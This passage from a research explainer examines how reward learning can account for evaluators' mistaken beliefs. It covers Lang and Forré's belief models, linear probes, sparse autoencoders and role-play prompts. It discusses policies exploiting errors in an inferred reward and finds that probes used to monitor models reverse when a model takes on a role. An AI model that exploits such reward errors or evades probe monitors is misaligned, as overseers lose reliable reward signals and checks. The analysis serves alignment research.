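Both equations need the same Ψ. Suppose the simulated beliefs are accurate, but the adapted model stores simplicity in the position where the capable model stores validity, and vice versa. Each half of the stand-in then has a perfect translation of its own. But a learner that fits the ratings would find weights that, when applied to the capable model's description of a program, put 3 on simplicity and 1 on validity. The resulting policy would value simple code three times as much as valid code. A developer therefore has to check that a translation found on trajectories also works on the simulated beliefs, even if each half gives good readings separately.

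The method doesn't require anyone to write Ψ down, because the learner fits weights to the ratings using ε̂ and applies them using λ̂, and neither step uses Ψ. It only requires that a suitable Ψ exists. Whether one does depends on how pretrained models represent human concepts and on whether prompting, retraining or restricting such a model can produce a suitable ε̂.

For a single evaluator, a condition weaker than covering is enough. The proof of the theorem uses covering only in step 1, to obtain one set of stand-in weights that reproduces this evaluator's G and G_O. If such weights exist and the stand-in is complete, the remaining steps still hold, even if the stand-in could not reproduce the returns of someone with different values. This is an inference from the proof, since the theorem itself assumes covering. For example, the stand-in can be good enough even if it misjudges what a reviewer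 believes about simplicity, provided the reviewer does not care about simplicity.

The weaker condition is hard to use as a test, though, because it refers to G, which the learner is trying to find. The one-feature "goodness" model meets it automatically (unless every rating is zero) and is useless for that reason. Covering depends only on the evaluator's concepts, beliefs and possible values, so a developer can look for evidence of it before knowing what this evaluator wants. A covering stand-in would also work for other evaluators who share those concepts and beliefs but weigh the concepts differently.

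### A hand, a button and a view from below

Lang and Forré illustrate covering with a small world inspired by the robot hand. A hand and a button each occupy one cell of a 2×2 grid, which makes 16 possible states. The button never moves. The hand can move left, right, up or down, or press, and a move into a wall has no effect. Each episode starts with the hand and the button in diagonally opposite corners and lasts three steps. The evaluator gives 1 point for every press while the hand is on the button, and nothing otherwise.

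The evaluator watches from below, so they see which column the hand and the button are in but not which row. They see presses but not movement commands, although they can infer a sideways move when the hand changes column. When several trajectories fit what they saw, the evaluator considers those trajectories equally likely.

Suppose the hand starts at the top left and the button is at the bottom right. If the hand moves down, then right, then presses, it hits the button. If it bumps into the left wall, moves right and presses, it misses. Both episodes look the same to the evaluator, who watches from below. Three commands could have produced the first step, which the evaluator can't see. Two run into a wall, and one moves the hand into the button's row. The evaluator therefore rates both episodes 1/3, its estimate of the chance of a hit. A learner that ignored the evaluator's beliefs would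 value the hit and the miss equally.

Three belief models could describe this evaluator. All three use the same probabilities over trajectories and assume that only presses can have value, but they differ in how finely they divide the possible presses and in which rewards they allow.

| Belief model | Features | Unknown weights | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's own | 11 kinds of state and action, ignoring rotations and reflections of the grid | 3 | None |
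| Symmetric stand-in | All 80 pairs of state and action | 3, because equivalent presses must have equal weights | None |
| Unrestricted stand-in | All 80 pairs of state and action | 16 | Some |

The evaluator does not care how the scene is oriented, so their own model distinguishes only three kinds of press: on the button, next to it and diagonally across from it. Call the three weights b, n and d. Three observations are enough to find them:

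- The hand stays in the other column and presses three times. Since every episode starts on a diagonal, the evaluator knows that all three presses were diagonal, and the rating is 3d.
- Nothing visible happens in the first step, after which the hand presses twice from the other column. The evaluator thinks it twice as likely that the hand hit a wall as that it moved next to the button, so the expected numbers of presses are 4/3 diagonal and 2/3 adjacent. The rating is 4d/3 + 2n/3.
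- Nothing visible happens in the first step, after which the hand moves into the button's column and presses. The rating is 2n/3 + b/3.

The evaluator's ratings are 0, 0 and 1/3, which give d = 0, n = 0 and b = 1. The learner has recovered the correct reward although the evaluator never saw for certain that the hand hit the button in these episodes.

A developer could use the symmetric stand-in without knowing the evaluator's 11 features. Ψ translates the stand-in's features into the evaluator's by adding up the strengths of all pairs that become identical after a rotation or reflection. The same sum converts both the actual count of each pair and the count the evaluator expects, so the translation is belief-compatible. In the other direction, Ψᵀ gives every pair the weight of its kind. This produces exactly the symmetric rewards that the stand-in allows, so the two models cover each other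 and have the same ambiguity, which in this case is none.

The unrestricted stand-in also covers the evaluator's model, but it allows equivalent presses to have different weights. For example, a reward function could give +t for pressing with the hand at the top left and the button at the top right, and −t for pressing with both in the corresponding bottom corners. Every trajectory has a vertically mirrored version that looks identical from below and that the evaluator considers equally likely. The evaluator therefore expects both kinds of press equally often, so these rewards cancel, and adding them to the correct reward function doesn't change any rating.

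However, they can change the best policy. If the hand starts at the bottom left and the button is at the top right, the hand can earn 1 point by reaching the button and pressing once, or 2t points by moving up and pressing twice next to it. If t is above 1/2, a policy trained on the inferred reward will press next to the button instead of on it. Symmetry rules out this reward function because it requires the weights t and −t to be equal, so t must be 0.

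### The trade-off between coverage and ambiguity

A symmetric stand-in can lead to the wrong reward if its symmetry assumption is false. Suppose an evaluator values hitting the button only when it is in the top row, but cannot tell the rows apart from below and considers them equally likely. All their ratings are then half what they were before. The symmetric stand-in fits these ratings perfectly by assigning a value of 1/2 to hitting the button in either row. This inferred reward is wrong, but nobody could detect the error from the ratings. The unrestricted stand-in covers this evaluator's model, but the ratings don't contain the information needed to determine which row matters.

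Lang and Forré find the same trade-off across a family of 16 models. The models differ in the rewards they allow and in their features, which can be single steps, whole trajectories, or coarser categories of either. A richer model is more likely to cover the evaluator's, but has at least as much ambiguity as any model that it covers. At one extreme, every trajectory is a separate feature with its own unknown weight, which makes 500 weights in the gridworld. This model can express any values, but every trajectory shares its observation with its upside-down twin, so there are at most 250 different ratings from which to infer the weights.

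Lang and colleagues show that a learner with a rich model can do worse than one that ignores the evaluator's beliefs. In one of their examples, some return functions that agree perfectly with the feedback have optimal policies that are worse than the policy ordinary RLHF would select. A developer who chooses a rich model therefore needs a way to choose among the return functions that fit the feedback.

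The representations of pretrained models typically contain thousands of numbers, so they are relatively rich. This helps with coverage, but completeness then requires the simulated beliefs to vary in every direction that matters for the returns of real trajectories. The developer can show the evaluator more varied observations or restrict the weights. Restricting the weights is easier, but it is safe only if the restrictions are true of the evaluator, which the developer may not be able to confirm from the ratings.

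### When the stand-in is slightly wrong

A stand-in made from a neural network will at best cover the evaluator's model approximately. Lang and Forré leave the theory of this case to future work and suggest extending a result by Lang and colleagues. That result concerns the older kind of belief model, in which the evaluator assigns a probability to every trajectory. Let **B** be the table of these probabilities. The learner uses a slightly wrong table, **B** + Δ, where the size of Δ is at most ρ. It chooses the return function G̃ whose perceived returns, calculated with the wrong table, come closest to those of the real evaluator in the least-squares sense. If the correct table leaves no ambiguity and ρ is small enough, then

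‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · C

where ‖G‖ is the overall size of the return function and C depends only on the evaluator's actual beliefs and the environment. Halving the error in the assumed beliefs halves the bound on the error in the return. Lang and colleagues also derive a bound on the regret of the resulting policy.

The constant C can be very large, and it grows as the evaluator's beliefs come closer to leaving some ambiguity. The code reviewer example shows why. Suppose programs o2 to o5 already determine the weights of syntax errors, simplicity and validity, so the learner only has to infer the weight of vulnerabilities from o1. The reviewer believes that o1 is valid and has a vulnerability of strength 1, and rates it −2. If an approximate model of the reviewer puts this strength at 1.1, the learner infers a weight of −5/1.1, or about −4.5, which is close to the correct −5.

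If o1 is instead a valid program in which the reviewer only faintly suspects a flaw, at a strength of 0.1, the rating is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. A stand-in that puts the suspicion at 0.2 is again wrong by 0.1, but the inferred weight is now −0.5/0.2 = −2.5, half the correct penalty. To work out the return of a valid program with a full-strength flaw, the learner multiplies the rating of the faintly suspicious program by ten and subtracts nine times the rating of o5, which also magnifies small errors. The inference is therefore more tolerant of a poor stand-in when the observations include cases where the evaluator clearly recognises a problem.

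The theorem gives no figure for how small ρ must be. Its bound also weakens in large environments, because ‖G‖ grows with the number of trajectories. With a million trajectories, each with a return of about 1, ‖G‖ is about 1,000, so the bound allows a large error on any one trajectory. The theorem assumes exact feedback and a correct account of what happened, but a pretrained model may also get λ̂ wrong. For instance, if the capable model detects a vulnerability at a strength of only 0.9, the program's return comes out 0.5 too high even with perfect weights. Lang and colleagues' experiments do not address these limitations, because they gave the learner the evaluator's exact beliefs.

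There is a similar result for models of human behaviour in general. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong et al. (2022) show that when a learner infers people's rewards from their behaviour, a small bias in that behaviour, chosen to do the most damage, can make the error in the inferred reward arbitrarily large. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the reward error is at most proportional to the error in the human model. Experiments on control tasks with simulated and human data supported the theory.

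A damaging bias of this kind is easy to construct for the code reviewer. If the reviewer's suspicion has a strength of only 0.01, the correct rating is 2.95. If the reviewer is slightly too generous and gives 3.05, the learner infers a weight of +5 and rewards vulnerabilities. Nobody would design a real evaluator's biases to cause this, which is a reason to expect the proportional bound to be more relevant in practice. But a stand-in's errors won't be random either. They are likely to concentrate on flaws that the capable model notices and the evaluator does not. Training the policy on the inferred return then favours behaviour that this return overrates.

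If the proportional bound applies, every improvement in the approximate model of the evaluator lowers the maximum error in the learned reward, so a developer can benefit from an imperfect model. Ignoring people's mistakes can do a lot of harm. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares learners given the kind of mistake a simulated person makes with learners that assume the person chooses well apart from random slips. In randomly generated environments and a driving task, the wrong assumption did far more harm than the differences between kinds of mistake. For example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a better one is too many steps away for them to take into account. A learner that doesn't account for the short-sightedness infers that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the distant one. The test involved planning mistakes and a learner with entirely the wrong kind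 of model, so it supports modelling the evaluator's errors in some way but doesn't show how accurate a model of their beliefs has to be.

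## Whether a model's internal features can be translated into human concepts

If the stand-in's features come from a pretrained model, as Lang and Forré propose, the translation Ψ has to turn the model's activations, λ̂(ξ), into the evaluator's features. Each row of Ψ is then a linear probe for one human feature. The four probes in the code reviewer's Ψ would have to give the exact strengths of vulnerability, syntax error, simplicity and validity in any program the agent might write.

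### The argument that a translation exists

Lang and Forré start from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a neural network represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations. The strength of the concept is then how far the representation extends in that direction, which a linear probe can measure. They cite studies that found human concepts in this form. They also cite sparse autoencoders, which break a representation into parts that people can often interpret, and regard them as close to a ready-made Ψ.

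However, a model cannot represent information it lacks. For example, people care whether the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture, is true, but Lang and Forré reason that only a vastly superhuman model could determine this. They design their method for future, very capable systems, so they assume that the model is good enough and that Ψ is exact.

A model's capability does not guarantee that its internal features can be translated into human concepts. If a model needs many pages of reasoning to settle a question, its representation of the question may not contain the answer. Information that the representation does contain may still be unreadable by a linear probe. Suppose two numbers in the representation record, as 1 or 0, whether a program acquires a lock on some data and whether it releases the lock. Doing one without the other is a bug. A linear probe for this bug must output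 0 for a program that does neither, so it cannot add a constant. To output 1 in both faulty cases, it must weight each number by 1, but then it outputs 2 for a correct program that does both. The two numbers determine whether there is a bug, but a linear probe can detect it only if the model has also computed the answer and stored it along a separate direction.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

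A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites a representation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the general construction, which in its common form works as follows:

1. Researchers run a language model on a large body of text, without changing the model, and collect its representations at one layer. Each is a list h of D numbers.
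2. An encoder turns h into a much longer list z of K numbers: z = f(W_e h + b_e). W_e is a matrix, b_e is a list of constants, and f is a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.
3. A decoder rebuilds the representation: ĥ = W_d z + b_d. Each column of the matrix W_d is a direction, and the entries of z determine how much of each direction to add.
4. Training brings ĥ close to h while keeping most entries of z at zero. One way to do this, which *Position* (2025) describes, is to add a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of z to the reconstruction error.

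The entries of z are called latents. To find out what a latent stands for, researchers look at the inputs that activate it most, or add its direction to a representation and see how the model's output changes. *Position* calls such a feature interpretable when its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that latents are easier to interpret than the directions that comparable methods find, even though the training needs no labels. Not needing labels would be valuable for reward learning because nobody has a list of the evaluator's features to use as labels.

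Lang and Forré describe an autoencoder as a linear map from representations to interpretable features, but only its decoder is linear, and the decoder maps latents to representations. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues accordingly write of "sparse, linear reconstructions" in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. The encoder contains the nonlinearity f, so it cannot serve as the linear map Ψ.

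A small example shows why the encoder needs f. Suppose each representation has two numbers, and the model stores three concepts, A, B and C, as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120° apart. The encoder takes the dot product of h with each direction and replaces negative results with zero.

| Concepts present | Representation h | Latents z |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
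| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | (0, 1, 0) |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | (0, 0, 1) |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The encoder recovers any single concept perfectly. When two are present, it finds the right pair, but at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel out and no method could detect them. The autoencoder therefore depends on few concepts being present at once. A linear map cannot get even the first three rows right. The three representations add up to zero, so a linear map's outputs would have to as well, but the correct outputs add up to (1, 1, 1).

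### The dimension limit

The same problem arises in any number of dimensions. If λ̂(ξ) has d entries, a linear map can recover at most d independent features exactly. Features are independent if none of them is always the same weighted sum of the others. The proof is short:

1. Every λ̂(ξ) is a weighted sum of d basis vectors.
2. Because Ψ is linear, Ψ(λ̂(ξ)) is the same weighted sum of the d vectors that Ψ produces from the basis.
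3. All the translated feature lists therefore lie in a space of at most d dimensions.
4. The true lists of m independent features span m dimensions. If the translation is exact, m cannot exceed d.

A representation with thousands of entries has enough room for four features, but a pretrained model uses the same space for everything else it represents, and most of that is unrelated to the reviewer. Suppose there are 4,096 entries, and each concept has a random direction of length 1. A probe that uses one concept's direction also picks up a little of every other concept. If 100 others are present at full strength, the typical error is √(100/4096), or about 0.16. With the reviewer's weight of −5 for vulnerabilities, that error changes a program's return by about 0.8. Training can improve the probe by turning it at right angles to the interfering directions, but the probe can be at right angles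 to at most 4,095 independent directions.

The limit also restricts which values the learner can express, because the learner fits one weight to each entry of the representation. In the example with A, B and C, any weights that penalise A and B by 5 each must reward C by 10, so the learner cannot represent an evaluator who dislikes all three equally.

A developer could raise the limit by choosing different machine features. Lang and Forré's theory doesn't require λ̂ to consist of raw activations, so it could be the list of latents, with the same encoder applied to the simulated beliefs. Ψ would then act on K entries instead of D. However, this would introduce more unknown weights, which tends to increase the ambiguity, and would lose whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. It would also help only if the latents matched human concepts well.

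### How well latents match human concepts

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents make concepts easier to read. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. For each text, they took the representation at the final token (a word or part of a word) from Google's language model Gemma-2-9B. Some probes used the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two answers. Others used the raw representation and were either standard linear probes or one of four other types. They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

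For each task, the researchers used validation data to choose the best method, once with latents among the options and once without, and compared the two choices on new data. Under normal conditions, they chose latents for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including latents slightly lowered the average score. Latents did not meaningfully improve results when training examples were scarce, when one answer was rare or when some labels were wrong. They beat the alternatives on only 2.2% of tasks. On a sample of 60 tasks, that figure rose to 19.6% when the latent probes could use every token of the text, then fell to 8.7% when the researchers gave the raw-representation probes a similar advantage.

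Latents also failed in ways that matter for Ψ. One latent, for the phrase "living room", distinguished English sentences containing the phrase from those without it, with an AUC of 0.99. After the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all. It tracked an English expression rather than the concept its label suggested. Another latent was an excellent detector of Italian subjects, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Ψ has to be right for every trajectory, including behaviour that the policy discovers only during training, so neither a plausible label nor a good fit to familiar examples is strong evidence that Ψ is right.

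Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the same pattern with a subtler concept, harmful intent in requests to a chatbot. Their training data included jailbreaks, which are additions to a request that trick a model into complying, and their test used other datasets and other jailbreaks. A plain linear probe scored 0.999 on the test. Probes that used several latents did almost perfectly on familiar data but less well on the test. The researchers also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction ĥ. These scored lower than probes trained on the original representation, by 0.002 on familiar data and 0.048 on the new data, so the information that the autoencoder discarded mattered more on the new data.

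These results weaken the case for relying on autoencoders but support relying on linear probes. Ψ needs a direction along which harmful intent can be read, whether or not the model treats it as a single concept. Smith and colleagues think the successful probe may have combined many concepts, and they doubt that models contain "true concepts" for an autoencoder to find. In a discussion of their results, Sam Marks, who has used autoencoders to remove unwanted concepts from classifiers, objects that even a perfect decomposition might not produce better probes. If so, comparing probes cannot show whether autoencoders find the right concepts.

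Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial data whose true features are known. In the conference version, three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, while their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct a representation fairly well from the wrong features. Real activations may be structured differently from the artificial data, but their true features are unknown. The probing results are also a poor guide to whether a stronger model would represent difficult properties, such as the correctness of a proof, because Gemma-2-9B is far weaker than current models.

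### Why a good classifier may be a poor measure

The near-perfect AUC scores of linear probes are still weaker evidence than the theory requires, because AUC depends only on ranking. Suppose a probe for vulnerabilities gives 0.1 and 0.4 for two equally safe programs, and 0.6 and 2.0 for two equally flawed ones. Its AUC is 1. But with a weight of −5, the policy would gain 7 points of inferred return by replacing the flawed program that scores 2.0 with the one that scores 0.6, though both are equally flawed. The two safe programs would also differ by 1.5 points when their returns should be equal. A reward learner needs accurate feature strengths, and training a policy on the inferred return rewards it for exploiting these errors.

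Some concepts may not lie along a single direction. Engels, Tegmark and others argued in a 2024 paper, which Kantamneni and colleagues cite, that not all features of language models are linear. For example, a model might space the days of the week evenly around a circle. A probe that points towards Wednesday would then give 1 for that day, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and lower values for the rest. A threshold between 0.62 and 1 would identify Wednesday without error. But if an evaluator wanted a delivery on Wednesday, a reward based on the probe's value would still give 62% of the full amount for a delivery on Thursday.

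No other linear probe would be exact either, even with an added constant. The line where it gives 0 would have to pass through the six wrong days, which are six points on a circle, and a straight line meets a circle at two points at most. A nonlinear probe could solve this, and Lang and Forré suggest trying such probes, but their guarantees cover only linear ones.

### Directions that affect the model's answers

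A probe can detect information that the model never uses. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper behind Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers looked for directions that do affect a model's behaviour. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the representation would change the final layer, averaged the result over 1,000 texts, and combined this average with the matrix that converts the final layer into token scores. This gives each token in the vocabulary a direction that represents the model's general tendency to produce that token now or later.

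In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The model would have answered "Soccer", but after they swapped the soccer and rugby components of its representation, it answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the swapped-in item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

The researchers also obtained a vector for each concept by asking the model to talk about it and recording the activations. They split this vector into a part built from a few token directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance. Swapping this part succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder, although the researchers scaled both parts to the same size.

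This is better evidence for linear concepts than a probe's accuracy, because changing the direction changed the answer. The method also detected judgements that appeared in neither the input nor the expected output. For instance, when the model read code with a bug, the token directions indicated that it had recognised the problem. A code reviewer's concept of "vulnerability" could plausibly be read in the same way.

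However, the token directions explained at most 10% of the variance of the activations at any layer. That small share could still include everything the evaluator cares about, but the result does not show this. The basic method also misses concepts that take more than one token to express, which would include many that evaluators look for. And because there are more tokens than dimensions, the same representation can be decomposed into token directions in many ways. The researchers chose among these decompositions by limiting the number of directions, usually to 25 or fewer, which is again a nonlinear step. The concepts that appear also depend on the question the model has to answer, so a translation found with one prompt may not work with another.

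### Why a machine might share human concepts

The experiments concern particular models and concepts. A more general reason to expect a translation would be that any good model of the world ends up with similar concepts. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which this is guaranteed. A variable is a natural latent of a set of observations if it meets two requirements:

- *Mediation:* for anyone who knows the variable, the observations contain no further information about one another.
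- *Redundancy:* it is possible to work out the variable even when any one of the observations is missing.

The bias of a bent coin approximately meets both requirements for a series of 1,000 tosses. Given the bias, one toss doesn't help predict another, and 999 tosses give almost as good an estimate of the bias as 1,000. The parity of the total number of heads fails the second requirement, because the total could be odd or even if a single toss is missing.

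*Natural Latents* also offers a reason why minds would tend to use such variables. A natural latent is the smallest summary that captures how the observations are related, which suits a system with limited capacity. It is also the most one can reliably know without depending on any single observation, which suits a system that must cope with missing inputs. When two agents make the same predictions, one agent's concept is guaranteed to translate into the other's if and only if the conditions hold. Concepts that fail the conditions may still translate.

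The guarantee has two gaps for reward learning. The translation need not be linear, and the guarantee assumes that both agents make the same predictions, while Lang and Forré consider a model that knows more than the evaluator. *Natural Latents* partly addresses the second gap by comparing an old scientific theory with a better one. Where the old theory already predicted correctly, its natural latents carry over to the new one. An evaluator's concepts should therefore be most likely to carry over to the model in areas the evaluator already understands well.

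Hidden flaws are a harder case. Whether a program runs is highly redundant information, because it shows up in the program's tests, logs and output. But a vulnerability may depend on a single line, and someone who has not seen that line cannot tell whether the flaw is there. The vulnerability then fails the redundancy requirement, so the theory provides no guarantee for one of the features the reviewer cares about most.

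The Platonic representation hypothesis is a broader conjecture that neural networks represent the world more similarly as they become more capable, because they all model the same reality. Even if this is true, it would not establish that Ψ exists, because two models can be very similar overall while one lacks an important feature. For example, if two models share 99 equally prominent features and one of them has one additional feature, they will agree almost completely on which inputs are alike, but no translation from the other model can recover the additional feature. Similarity among networks is also only indirect evidence about people, who have different senses, a smaller working memory and different goals, although much of the networks' training data is human writing.

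### When one side lacks a concept

If the evaluator cares about something that the machine does not represent, two trajectories can have the same λ̂ but different λ. No function, linear or otherwise, can then translate λ̂ into λ correctly. This can happen even with a very capable model if the evaluator has private information, such as a company's unwritten rules. Lang and Forré leave to future work the case where the evaluator knows things that the learned return function cannot access.

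A learner that lacks a concept will attribute the ratings to the features it has, without any signal that a concept is missing. Suppose the reviewer also dislikes code that breaks an in-house naming rule, with a weight of −2, and that every simple program in the sample happens to break the rule. A valid program that is not simple gets a rating of 3, and a valid, simple one gets 3 + 1 − 2 = 2. A learner without the concept of the naming rule infers a weight of −1 for simplicity. This weight fits every rating, but it leads the learner to discourage simple code that follows the rule. Some researchers use the term concept alignment for the problem of getting a learner's concepts to agree with people's. This problem has to be at least partly solved before the learner can infer what people value.

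A model may also have concepts that people lack. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a method for extracting such concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself, and chose chess positions that illustrated them. Four top grandmasters improved at solving these positions during the study. The researchers conclude that AlphaZero may contain chess knowledge that people don't have but can learn. With only four participants, all among the best players in the world, the study shows that this kind of teaching is possible but not how often it would work. Chess players can also judge a new concept by whether it helps them win, whereas an evaluator who learns a new concept still has to decide how much it matters.

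Concepts that the model has and humans lack do not prevent an exact translation, because Ψ can leave them out, but they can add to the ambiguity. It may also be unclear whether a new concept belongs under an old one. If a coding agent's programs contained a kind of weakness that no reviewer had thought of, Ψ would have to classify it as a vulnerability or not, and the reviewer might have no settled view. A reviewer who came to understand the weakness might start to care about it separately, which would add a feature to their ontology, but Lang and Forré's theory assumes that the list of features is fixed.

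## Prompting or training a model to share the evaluator's beliefs

A perfect translation of the capable model's description of trajectories is only half of what the method needs. The same Ψ must also turn the simulated beliefs into the evaluator's real ones:

Ψ(ε̂(o)) = ε(o)

The code reviewer missed the vulnerability in program o5, so the probe for vulnerabilities must read 1 when the capable model processes this program and 0 when the adapted model does. For o1 it must read 1 both times, because the reviewer noticed that flaw. The adapted model therefore has to share the reviewer's blind spots without losing anything the reviewer can see. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal. Their suggestions include prompting the capable model to think as the evaluator would and fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on new data.

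### What a belief prompt changes

Prompting leaves the model itself alone and puts some text in front of the observation:

ε̂(o) = λ̂(prompt, o)

Lang and Forré's example of such a prompt is "Think about the following input like a typical human evaluator:". The developer records the model's activations and ignores any answer it generates. The prompt has to come before the program because, in most language models, each token's representation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so an instruction after the program could not affect the representations of the program's tokens.

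Extra text can also shift the representation in ways unrelated to anyone's beliefs. If the prompt raised the vulnerability probe's reading by 0.3 for every program, the reviewer would appear slightly suspicious of all code. To check for this, a developer could put a neutral text of similar length in front of the trajectories. If both texts cause the same shift, it only adds a constant to every return.

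The word "typical" in the sample prompt is another problem, because ε describes the beliefs of the specific person who gave the rating. A security specialist and a student will miss different flaws. A more specific prompt could state the reviewer's experience, how much time they had and which tests they ran.

Lang and Forré do not specify any training examples for fine-tuning. Ratings alone would be a poor choice, because many combinations of beliefs and values produce the same ratings. A developer could instead ask evaluators which flaws they noticed in a sample of programs and train the model to predict their replies. The replies would only cover features that someone thought to ask about, so the method would depend on the model generalizing to other features.

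With either approach, the model's answers might match the evaluator's while its representations do not. Lang and Forré accept that models can simulate how particular people behave, but consider it unclear whether the simulation extends to their internal representations. Evidence about the answers is easier to collect and already gives some reason for caution.

### Imitating someone who knows less

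*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) had language models play the participants in well-known studies of human behaviour. One of these concerned the wisdom of crowds, the finding that people's guesses at a quantity vary widely but the average or median guess is often close to the truth. The simulated participants answered ten general-knowledge questions, such as how many bones an adult human has. Five of the questions came from an earlier study with 52 people. With one of the six models, most simulated participants gave the exact answer to all ten questions, which real people almost never do. The paper calls this the hyper-accuracy distortion, and it grew stronger as the models became larger and more aligned.

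The result is weak evidence about what a careful prompt could achieve today, because those models are several generations old and current ones follow instructions much better. But the trend was unfavourable for a method intended for very capable models. An imitation of the reviewer with this distortion would detect the flaw in o5.

A model prompted or trained to share the evaluator's beliefs has to make the same mistakes as the evaluator, not just the same number of mistakes. Suppose 100 programs each contain a flaw and the reviewer misses 20 of them. An unadapted model that notices every flaw is wrong about the reviewer's beliefs in those 20 cases. A prompted model that misses 20 flaws at random would share only about 4 of the reviewer's misses. It would be wrong about the reviewer's beliefs in about 32 cases, 16 where only the reviewer missed the flaw and 16 where only the model did, so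 it would predict those beliefs less accurately than the unadapted model despite matching the reviewer's error rate.

To do better, a model has to work out what a particular person would overlook. Psychologists study a related ability with false-belief tasks, in which participants predict how a character will act on a belief that they know is false. The evidence on whether language models can do this is mixed. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) cites Street and others, who reported that models perform as well as adults on complex tasks of this kind, and Ullman, who reported that trivial changes to the tasks make models fail.

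Even reliable success on these tasks would not show that a model can predict the mistake made by the reviewer of o5. The character in a false-belief story is usually wrong because they did not see something, and the story describes what they saw. The reviewer saw the whole program, so predicting their mistake requires information about which kinds of flaw they find hard to recognise. The text of the program does not contain that information.

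### What role-play does to a model's representations

A prompted model might answer as the reviewer would while its representation still encodes the flaw. Lang and Forré raise this possibility because Azaria and Mitchell, and separately Burns and colleagues, had found that a linear probe can sometimes detect from a model's representations whether a statement is true, even when the model's output is false.

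Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, examined what happens to such probes when a model takes on a role. They worked mainly with the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, and proceeded as follows:

1. They wrote yes-or-no questions with known answers, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum.
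2. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the representation of the answer.
3. They trained a linear probe to separate factual answers from false ones when no conversation came before the question.
4. They put a conversation in front of other questions and applied the same probe.

In the first conversation, a user declares that it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples of reversed answers follow. The model's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, and the probe reversed too, scoring false answers as more factual than true ones. A probe for ethical answers also reversed. Both probes may have been tracking which answer the model was supposed to give, rather than truth or ethics.

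The researchers then trained a new factuality probe on examples with and without the opposite-day conversation, always using the real answers as labels. They wanted to find a direction that tracks the facts even when the model's answers reverse. Together, the two probes suggest that, under the same prompt, one direction in the representation can track the model's role while another tracks the truth.

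However, the new probe also reversed in longer conversations. In one, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The researchers chose this second, more dramatic conversation partly because the factual answers to questions about it should be less ambiguous. After each conversation, the probe still worked on general facts but ranked the answers to questions on the topic of the conversation the wrong way round. The model's own accuracy changed in a similar way:

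| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The researchers replayed existing scripts as if Gemma had written them, and a conversation that Gemma did take part in had a similar effect. When the script was an argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the probe's readings switched back and forth with the side that the model was playing. Lampinen and colleagues therefore attribute the changes to role-play and doubt that the model's underlying knowledge or "beliefs" changed. Whether they changed doesn't matter for reward learning, because the method uses only the numbers in the representation.

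These results are discouraging for monitoring models with probes but more encouraging for belief prompts, which rely on a role changing what the model represents as true. The change was also selective, which is necessary for modelling a reviewer who misses some flaws and notices others. It was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version, so larger models may be easier to adapt this way.

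But in these conversations, the model's side of the script had already asserted the unusual claims before the researchers tested the probe. Nothing in a belief prompt asserts that o5 is safe, so the model has to infer that the reviewer would think so, which probably requires it to detect the flaw first. The probe's readings changed much less when the model had merely written a science-fiction story at the user's request, and a one-line request to think like someone else may be closer to that case than to a long conversation in character.

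In the opposite-day experiment, the instruction alone weakened the separation between true and false answers, and the readings reversed only after the examples followed. This suggests that a developer could improve the prompt by adding examples of the reviewer's past judgements, including some where the reviewer missed a flaw. It is unclear whether examples would work as well for one person's particular oversights as for a blanket reversal. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations and concepts, and they read the representation after an answer was already in place, which may have influenced the result.

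### Why the belief must use the same direction

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) argues that language models represent other people's beliefs alongside their own. Such representations would help a developer read off what the reviewer believes. But if the model's belief and the reviewer's occupy separate directions, the condition on Ψ fails.

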